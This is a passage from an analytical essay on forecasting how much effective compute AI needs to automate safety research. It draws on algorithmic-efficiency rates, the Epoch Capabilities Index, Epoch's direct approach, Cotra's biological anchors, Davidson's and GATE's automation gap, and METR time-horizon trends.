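| Anson Ho's best guess | 10x | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| MIRI, low end | 16x | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| MIRI, high end | 60x | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The most reasonable central estimate seems to be 3 to 4 OOMs, because the two lowest rates leave out reinforcement learning and the two highest describe catching up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a rule of thumb of about 15x effective compute a year, which gives 2.9 OOMs. He also put the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so 3.7 OOMs would equal between two and a half and four such steps.

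If the best system of spring 2024 used 3 × 10²⁵ operations (an illustrative figure), a gain of 3.7 OOMs puts today's best at the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2024 methods. A gain of 2.9 OOMs would put it at 2.6 × 10²⁸, and a gain of 6.2 at nearly 5 × 10³¹. If Cirstea's "not many more OOMs" meant three, developers have probably covered all or nearly all of them, and if he meant five or six, they are probably more than halfway.

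### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Reinforcement learning fits the definition of effective compute in principle. Its operations, including those used to generate the model's attempts, are part of training, so they can be added to the pre-training total. Greenblatt reasons this way about OpenAI's early reasoning models. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he counts that as at least one OOM. But developers publish very little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the published efficiency rates mostly reflect pre-training.

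Leaving out reinforcement learning compute, or counting only the total, can make a temporary boost look like a lasting trend. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on pre-training and raises reinforcement learning from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning compute has grown a hundredfold, but total training compute has only roughly doubled. If the model improves as much as it would have with ten times the pre-training, dividing ten by two gives a fivefold efficiency gain. The developer would struggle to repeat this, because another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would take 10²⁸ operations. Redwood Research similarly warned in 2025 that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the available compute.

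Compute spent at answering time doesn't fit the definition because it isn't training compute, yet a model that writes a longer chain of thought usually scores higher. Ho and Berg, in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, estimated that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved scores on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. A measure of effective compute counts that full OOM as a gain from the method and leaves out the reasoning models' much higher running costs.

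Comparing systems at a fixed budget per task avoids this problem. For automated safety research, the budget should be the one set in the target, which equals the team's salaries. A system that could do the research only at a thousand times that cost would not have reached the target.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a substitute

Since nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the newest models used, it is tempting to measure capability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on a different numerical scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

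score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The 2025 paper estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models connect them.

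Epoch AI gives the following values in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and, for the newest model, in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The values differ by a few tenths of a point between editions.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

To turn points into OOMs, we need to know how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. With k = 0.168, it adds 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 units on the paper's own scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and 24 points apart on the index, so one OOM adds about 9 points. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was 0.17 units above GPT-4, which puts it near 130 on the index. GPT-6 Astra is 37 points higher, or 4.2 OOMs. The lowest value of k from the three model families would give 5.9 OOMs, and the highest would give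 3.5.

This is close to the 3.7 in the table, but it's only a partial check because the 6x rate used to get 3.7 depends on the same k. The conversion assumes that an OOM adds the same number of points at every level, and that a slope taken from Meta's older models applies to systems that gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning. It also treats capability as a single number, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks they used also test mathematics and reasoning more than other skills. A system could gain many points and still be poor at choosing a research question, which would matter a great deal for conceptual safety work.

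### When the old method cannot match the new one

Effective compute presupposes that the old method could do as well as the new one if it had enough compute. Solving the scaling law L = L₀ + A × C^(−α) for compute shows what happens when it can't:

C = (A / (L − L₀))^(1/α)

As the target error L approaches L₀, the lowest error the old method can reach, the compute needed grows without limit, and below L₀ no amount of compute is enough. If α is 0.05, each halving of the remaining distance to L₀ multiplies the compute by 2²⁰, or about a million. Near that floor, a new method that is only slightly better can therefore look equivalent to six OOMs more compute. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency ratio as potentially undefined where the old method levels off. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* describes a milder version of the problem in image recognition. An easy error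 threshold makes the gain from better methods look small, because old models can reach it with more compute, while a hard threshold makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Distillation fits the definition poorly for a different reason. It lets a developer reach a known level of capability with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer who has never trained a larger model exceed that level with the compute they already have. Efficiency gains in different abilities also don't simply multiply. If methods become ten times more efficient at mathematics one year and ten times more efficient at programming the next, they haven't become a hundred times more efficient at either.

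Tom Davidson discussed the undefined ratio with a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. Davidson had suggested that a paradigm shift might bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute. This confused the reader, because any rise in capabilities is by definition a rise in effective compute. The reader suggested that Davidson might mean that no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up, making the increase infinite. Davidson replied that the size of the increase depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. If doubling compute in a new paradigm raised capabilities as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today, progress could amount to more than ten orders of magnitude in the old units but only a couple in the new ones.

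In Davidson's example, 0.3 OOM in the new paradigm is equivalent to 3 OOMs in the old one, so a gap measured in old units is ten times as many OOMs as in new units. For the change from LSTMs to transformers, the ratio was only 1.39. A forecaster who says that three OOMs remain is therefore assuming that today's methods could reach the target with a thousand times the compute. If they can't reach it at any scale, the gap can't be measured in today's units, even though a new method might close it quickly.

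Davidson also measured AI progress in years at a past rate, a unit Greenblatt offers as an alternative to OOMs. Using it doesn't require comparing compute between methods, but forecasters have to state the reference period. In 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.69 units a year after April 2024, compared with 0.35 before, so a year of progress at the later rate equals nearly two years at the earlier rate.

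## Estimates from the compute needed for human-level performance

A forecaster who knows roughly how much effective compute today's systems have still needs to know how much the target requires. Some methods start with the effective compute at which AI would match people at a demanding task or at all mental work, then work down to the target. One is Epoch AI's "direct approach", which Cirstea suggested as a rough upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set it out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

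### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its writing from the expert's. They measure how close a model is to that point by how much text a judge must read to tell the two apart.

They begin with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to language models trained on internet text:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

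This splits the removable part of the error into two terms, one for the number of parameters, N, and one for the number of training tokens, D. Together they are the excess error. For any amount of compute, some split between parameters and tokens makes the excess as small as possible. With the constants that Epoch AI lists (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the smallest excess works out as

excess error ≈ 716 × (compute / 6)^(−0.154)

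where the exponent 0.154 is αβ / (α + β).

The next step assumes an ideal judge who must decide whether a human expert or the model wrote a text, and who knows exactly how likely each was to write it. The excess error is the average evidence each token gives this judge, in natural-logarithm units. The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence token by token, and stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 2.20 in these units. The judge is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the net evidence averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing this by the average evidence per token gives the number of tokens the judge should expect to read.

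Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people need a fixed multiple of the ideal judge's reading, which they call the slowdown factor. No reliable data on it existed, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The resulting distribution has a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. For a human judge, then,

text needed = slowdown × 1.76 / excess error

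Finally, the length of text is used as a proxy for the length of the task. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that an opponent is a chess program, and nearly all games end sooner, the program plays about as well as a grandmaster. By the same reasoning, a model that goes undetected for the length of a scientific paper can do the work of writing one.

### A text as long as a research paper

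Epoch AI puts the average paper at 8.4 pages of 500 words, or about 5,600 tokens. With the median slowdown, the required excess error is

53.1 × 1.76 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167

For comparison, the formula gives an excess of 0.21 for Chinchilla, the 2022 model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law. Solving for compute gives

compute = 6 × (716 / 0.0167)^6.51 ≈ 9 × 10³⁰ operations

Epoch AI lists A as 306, but the study by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 406. Using 406 slightly more than doubles the result, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties. With an exponent of 6.51, a text twice as long needs about 90 times the compute, and a text ten times as long needs 6.5 OOMs more. The table below repeats the calculation for other lengths and slowdowns. The shortest and longest texts are the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for the length that matters, and 21,000 tokens is its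 midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Length of text | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 10^32.8 | 10^28.0 | 10^23.2 |
| 5,600 tokens (one paper) | 10^35.7 | 10^31.0 | 10^26.1 |
| 21,000 tokens | 10^39.4 | 10^34.7 | 10^29.9 |
| 222,000 tokens | 10^46.1 | 10^41.4 | 10^36.6 |

Varying the slowdown factor alone across its plausible values changes the requirement for a single paper by more than nine OOMs. The scaling law adds further uncertainty, because Epoch AI gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Raising both by that amount lowers the central estimate for one paper by about four OOMs, and lowering both by the same amount raises it by about six.

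To compare the central figure of 9 × 10³⁰ operations with today's systems, we convert it to the methods of spring 2024. If methods improved threefold a year after early 2022, it becomes about 10³⁰. The illustrative figure for today's best system was 1.5 × 10²⁹, so the gap would be 0.8 OOM. With a text of 21,000 tokens, the gap would be 4.6 OOMs. Both gaps are probably too small, because the figure for today's system includes gains from reinforcement learning, which don't necessarily make a model's text harder to tell from a person's.

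The worked case also requires far more text than people have written. The best split for 9 × 10³⁰ operations is about 36 trillion parameters and 40,000 trillion tokens, which is 4,000 times the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier example training run. Developers would have to make up the shortfall with better methods or synthetic data.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Researchers could also apply the whole method to chess or Go and compare its estimate with the compute that mastering those games actually took. Even a rough measurement of the slowdown factor would remove several OOMs of uncertainty, because the compute requirement depends so steeply on it.

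### A soft upper bound

Imitating humans perfectly is harder than matching their competence. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make, and an AI could likewise do excellent research in a style that is obviously not human. A developer who trains a model directly for good research may therefore need less compute than one who trains a model to pass as human, so the result is an upper bound. The bound is soft because it depends on the assumed slowdown, text length and scaling law, all of which are uncertain.

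Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few OOMs if models of this general kind remain dominant. In its forecasts, it moves every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵, measured in OOMs. In the worked case, 10³¹ becomes about 10^29.3, or 10^28.3 with the methods of spring 2024. On the illustrative figures, developers are already almost an OOM past that level.

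Epoch AI also lowers the probability it assigns to compute requirements that training runs had already reached by 2023 without transforming the economy. It does this gradually rather than ruling out everything below 10²⁵, because a run that fails at 10²⁵ is also evidence against slightly higher requirements. The same correction today would have to include runs several orders of magnitude larger that also haven't transformed the economy.

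### When the bound does not apply to research

A model could reach the required error by writing convincing papers about experiments that nobody ran, because an invented result can look as plausible as a real one to a judge who has only the text. But Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, so the judge could repeat the experiments. The model would then have to run experiments to pass, and we can't use a scaling law for text to estimate how much compute it takes to learn to do so.

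A worse judge has a larger slowdown factor, which lowers the estimated compute requirement. A judge with a slowdown of 290 uses only 1/290 of the available evidence. If that judge overlooks a missing control or a false step in a proof, the model passes without being competent. For safety research, the factor should describe the most careful reviewers available, which raises the requirement.

The finished paper is also much shorter than the work behind it, which includes code, logs, failed experiments and arguments about what to try next. If the full record of a project is 222,000 tokens long, the median slowdown gives a requirement of 10^41.4. That may still be a valid upper bound, but it's too high to be useful.

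The last difficulty is the floor, L₀. Its fitted value, about 1.7, combines the real unpredictability of human text with anything this kind of model can never learn. If the real unpredictability is just 0.017, or 1%, lower than this value, no amount of compute brings the model close enough to fool the judge for a whole paper, so the method gives no finite bound.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines used a weighted combination of six biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. Another was the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Estimates for training a network about as powerful as a brain fell between these two, and depended on how long the network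 has to work on a task before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Lengthening that time from ten seconds to a month raises the training compute by about five OOMs.

The combined distribution spans more than 20 OOMs, with a middle value of about 10^36.5 operations with 2020 methods. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the more exotic comparisons hardly affect the result because the highest and lowest cancel out. The estimate for a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days is near the average.

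The link to the methods of 2020 is weak. Cotra judged that the technology of the time was about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422*, on the same blog, credits a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, with the objection that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. That can't be right for an estimate of effective compute, because the number of actual operations required has to fall as methods improve.

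### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy builds on Cotra's requirement and adds a lower milestone. He asked how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

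His best guess was 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He took about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods as the requirement for all tasks, and thought that 10²⁷ would not be enough for 20% of them, so the gap had to be below 9 OOMs. The other evidence conflicts:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would cover the distance, which gives 5 OOMs.
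- In humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he wrote, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120, enough to cover the distance. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much compute to train, which gives 2 OOMs.
- If AI can do a fifth of tasks after training on very short ones but needs training on month-long tasks to do the rest, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
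- It is often impractical to automate part of a job. AI that can do so without much reorganisation may be nearly able to do the whole job, which makes the gap smaller.

None of this evidence directly measures how the share of tasks AI can do rises with compute. The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3 rests on one person's impression of two models. The brain comparison, as Davidson points out, ignores the possibility that AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, in which case it could reach 20% of tasks early and 100% late. The range of 1 to 8 OOMs therefore summarizes his findings better than the single figure of 4.

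Davidson's gap is the distance between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, so it equals the distance from today's systems only if they are at the 20% level. By his best guesses, reaching 20% takes 10³² operations with 2020 methods. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2024, the illustrative figure for today's best system is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10³¹ operations with 2020 methods. That is 0.9 OOM below the requirement for 20% of tasks and 4.9 OOM below the requirement for all of them.

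### The same gap in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation would affect the world economy, includes Davidson's gap as an adjustable setting. Between the point where further automation begins and the point where it is complete, the automated share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × OOMs since the start / gap

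The user sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, which used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and full automation at 10^36.5. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the default fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of about 6 OOMs. Epoch AI chose this default by assuming that a decade of growth would add 5 OOMs and bring AI to roughly 20% automation, with 6 OOMs left.

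The low setting is closer to what people with short timelines expect. Some AI researchers think capabilities will improve rapidly over a fairly small increase in compute, so Epoch AI considered a case where 2 OOMs take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. If progress is linear in OOMs, the other half takes another 2, for a total of 4, or about 0.4 of the distance. So even GATE's fast case has a gap as large as Davidson's best guess. Going from nothing to full automation in 2 OOMs would require progress to be twice as fast per OOM, or to speed up sharply after the halfway point.

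The units also seem inconsistent, because Cotra's requirement of 10^36.5 assumes 2020 methods, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. If software improves threefold a year, five years of progress are worth 2.4 OOMs. Correcting for this would shorten the whole distance from 10.8 to 8.4 OOMs and the default gap from about 6 to 4.6.

In both models, developers can use less compute for training if they use more to run the AI. Davidson thought this might cut the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. By default in GATE, two extra OOMs of running compute replace one OOM of training compute, up to 2.5 OOMs of training compute. A safety team whose budget for running AI equals its spending on salaries could make only part of this substitution.

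### From the whole economy to safety research

We can use the same straight line for a single field. Suppose AI can now readily do 20% of safety research, measured in working time, and that the share rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The distance to a share p is then

distance = gap × (p − 0.2) / 0.8

With AI 50 times faster than people, p was 68% for a threefold speed-up in working time, 91.8% for a tenfold one and 98.6% for a thirtyfold one. The next table combines these values of p with several gap sizes. All the distances are illustrative.

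| Gap from 20% to 100% of tasks | Threefold | Tenfold | Thirtyfold | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM (Davidson's low end) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 OOMs (brain size) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 OOMs (Davidson's best guess) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 6 OOMs (GATE's default) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 8 OOMs (Davidson's high end) | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8 |

Reaching a threefold speed-up requires covering 60% of the distance to full automation, and reaching a thirtyfold one requires covering nearly all of it. Saying that Cirstea's target is "not many more OOMs" away is therefore about the same as saying that the gap to full automation is small. Speeding up the whole field would be harder still, because these figures ignore limits on compute for experiments.

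The starting point could be wrong in either direction. Davidson assumed that automating AI research and development takes somewhat less compute than automating the rest of the economy. In his example, AI that can do 20% of economic tasks may already be able to do 40% of the tasks in research and development. With a gap of 4 OOMs, that difference amounts to 1 OOM. Like AI development, safety research happens mostly on computers and involves a lot of programming. But it has less clear feedback, as Wehner's scores showed, and more conceptual work, so a discount estimated for AI development may not fully apply to it.

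The straight line is a simplifying assumption. If the last tenth of safety research consists of choosing questions and judging whether an argument is sound, it could take far more compute than an average tenth of the economy. That would barely change the estimates in the threefold column, but it could add several OOMs to those in the thirtyfold column. Davidson's shares are also weighted by economic value, while the shares here are weighted by working time.

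The economy-wide figure is an upper bound for safety research only if it measures the compute AI needs to do literally all cognitive tasks. Safety research is such a small part of the economy that AI could do 99.9% of tasks by value and still be unable to do it.

### How these estimates have fared

Progress has been faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model, with his settings, predicted AI able to do all cognitive tasks by 2040. (The median in his own simulations was 2043.) Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. John Crox's separate recalculation of Davidson's model, described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gave 2030.

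The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for more general systems. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other main part of her model. She and Davidson estimated growth of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Over six years, the difference is about 2.2 OOMs.

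These corrections changed the estimate of how fast developers are approaching the compute requirement, but not the estimate of the requirement itself. Crox's date of 2030 still depends on Cotra's distribution, centred near 10³⁶ operations, and on Davidson's guess that going from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them takes 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Faster growth in effective compute isn't evidence for either number.

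The abilities of AI systems are a better test, though so far a loose one. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by February 2026 they could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. It concludes that Cotra's lowest brain-based estimate, which assumed that training on tasks of a few seconds would be enough, is wrong. It also doubts the highest one, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year. That leaves the middle of her range, though long conceptual projects in safety research may be harder to split than most.

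It is harder to tell whether AI has reached Davidson's 20% mark. Anthropic's figure of 26% is close, but it describes one company's research and development. Revenue suggests a much lower figure for the economy as a whole. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year. AI Futures put the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $20 billion in late 2025, growing about fourfold a year. Revenue understates what AI could readily do, since companies take time to adopt it and keep much of the benefit themselves, but this probably doesn't account for such a large gap.

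## Estimates that extrapolate measured progress

Forecasters can also start from today's systems and estimate how much further a steady trend in AI progress must continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this approach in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that larger training runs added roughly half an OOM a year and better algorithms another half, and he expected 3 to 6 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, so he thought a second such step could plausibly produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job. His count covered only the inputs to progress. He relied on impression to judge whether another step of that size would be enough, and later forecasters have tried to base that judgment on measurement.

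### METR's time horizon

Most of them use the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled people typically need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

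probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

The constant s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would take, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar difficulty. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

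Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's time horizon estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if it has tasks the model fails, and it was running out of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the Opus 4.6 estimate was.

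*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from another news report, so they are less certain than METR's own earlier ones.

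The doubling time depends on the period measured. With the larger task suite that METR (2026) adopted in January, it was 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. Later estimates are mostly near four months.

### From doublings to OOMs

A trend in horizons becomes an effective-compute gap through one formula:

gap in OOMs = log2(target horizon / current horizon) × doubling time in years × OOMs gained per year

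Suppose the target is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and today's horizon is 16 hours. The target is then 125 times longer, or about seven doublings away. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year (Greenblatt's rule of thumb), the gap is 2.0 OOMs if horizons double every 89 days, 2.8 if they double every four months, and 4.5 if they double every 196 days. The table below varies the target and the success rate. For 80% success, it starts from a horizon of 4 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads this figure for Mythos Preview from METR's chart. All the gaps are illustrative.

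| Target horizon | Success rate | 89 days | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 working month | 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 working year | 50% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 working year | 80% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 3 working years | 50% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 working years | 80% | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

If the November figures are right, the starting point is 40 hours, and reaching a working year would take 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 2.0 OOMs of effective compute.

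Many critics object to the 50% bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the central weakness of these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to both figures gives s = 0.58, which implies horizons of about 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. At four months per doubling, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add 1.4 OOMs for this model, and requiring 99% would add 4.5. The 4.5 figure relies on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, but expects its trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

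How reliable AI must be at safety research depends on how easily people notice its failures. If a failed experiment is obvious, a team can run it again, and 50% reliability may be good enough. But a flawed argument that a system is safe may look just like a sound one, so even 80% reliability would be poor for that work.

The formula also needs a growth rate for effective compute from the same period as the doubling time. If effective compute has grown faster than 1.2 OOMs a year since 2024, each recent doubling took more of it than the formula assumes, and the gap is larger. At 1.6 OOMs a year, the estimated gap rises from 2.8 OOMs to 3.7. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and verification software, which raises a related problem. Gains from software around a model don't come from training, so attributing them to effective compute overstates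 how much each OOM improves performance.

### Horizon against training compute

Whitfill and colleagues compared models that differ only in training compute, instead of tracking progress over time. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, its logarithm should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

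It roughly did, across about four OOMs of compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the 30 data points, after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The fit rose to 95% after a correction for models that had too many parameters for their training data, or too few. The slope was about 0.454, so

horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.454

Each OOM multiplies the horizon by 2.8, so it doubles every 0.66 OOM. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year would take 4.6 OOMs, almost the same as the 4.5 OOMs implied by the 196-day doubling time.

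This doesn't fit the recent trend so well. If every doubling takes 0.66 OOM and horizons double every four months, effective compute must be growing by 2.0 OOMs a year, well above the 1.2 to 1.6 implied by the central estimate for 2024 to 2026. Either progress is faster than that estimate, or an OOM now adds more to the horizon than it did for these two families, which came before the large increase in reinforcement learning. The gap stays at 4.6 OOMs under the first explanation and falls towards 2 or 3 under the second. Comparing a family of 2026 models trained by one recipe at several sizes would settle it, but nobody has published that comparison.

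The slope also helps to forecast what happens if compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, so horizons in their model grow in proportion to compute. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Adding human researchers to the model means that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%. The model assumes that AI labour can't speed up algorithmic progress by itself, but people with short timelines expect that it will.

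The trend also levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. A curve whose slope falls with compute fitted slightly better, at 97%, and raised the forecast delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider data from two families decisive. If models did reach a working week in 2026, they did so earlier than even the undelayed trend predicted, which is evidence against a strong levelling-off so far. But reaching it early doesn't show how a slowdown in compute would affect progress, because that slowdown hasn't happened yet.

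### Clean tasks and open-ended research

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways in which they differ from real work, several of which METR had acknowledged: models don't have to deal with other agents, they seldom have to economise on resources, and their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks these people probably took longer than an expert who already knew the project would, since they started with little context. Naam estimates that they took up to ten times as long. If the human times are too long by the same factor at every task length, the doubling time doesn't change. But if "a working year" means a year of an experienced researcher's time, correcting a tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, or 1.3 OOMs if each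 doubling takes four months.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends outside software, though with less robust data. The time horizons themselves were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automated tests scored it.

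AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own research work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of such tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives these rough figures:

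| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points proves little, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured ranges. Still, they help to explain why people read the same data so differently, because the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, also gets 16 minutes for 80% success, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate the OpenAI figure 33-fold, and concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both the level and growth of AI's abilities.

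His conclusion about the level is well supported. His conclusion about growth depends on which success rate matters, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Extrapolating from the 50% figures in the table to a working year requires 9.8 doublings. At five months per doubling and 1.2 OOMs a year, that comes to 4.9 OOMs, nearly twice the 2.8 OOMs from METR's clean tasks at four months per doubling.

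The most worrying results for safety research concern judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November study, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't extend to choosing what to measure or deciding whether an argument holds, which are a large part of conceptual safety work.

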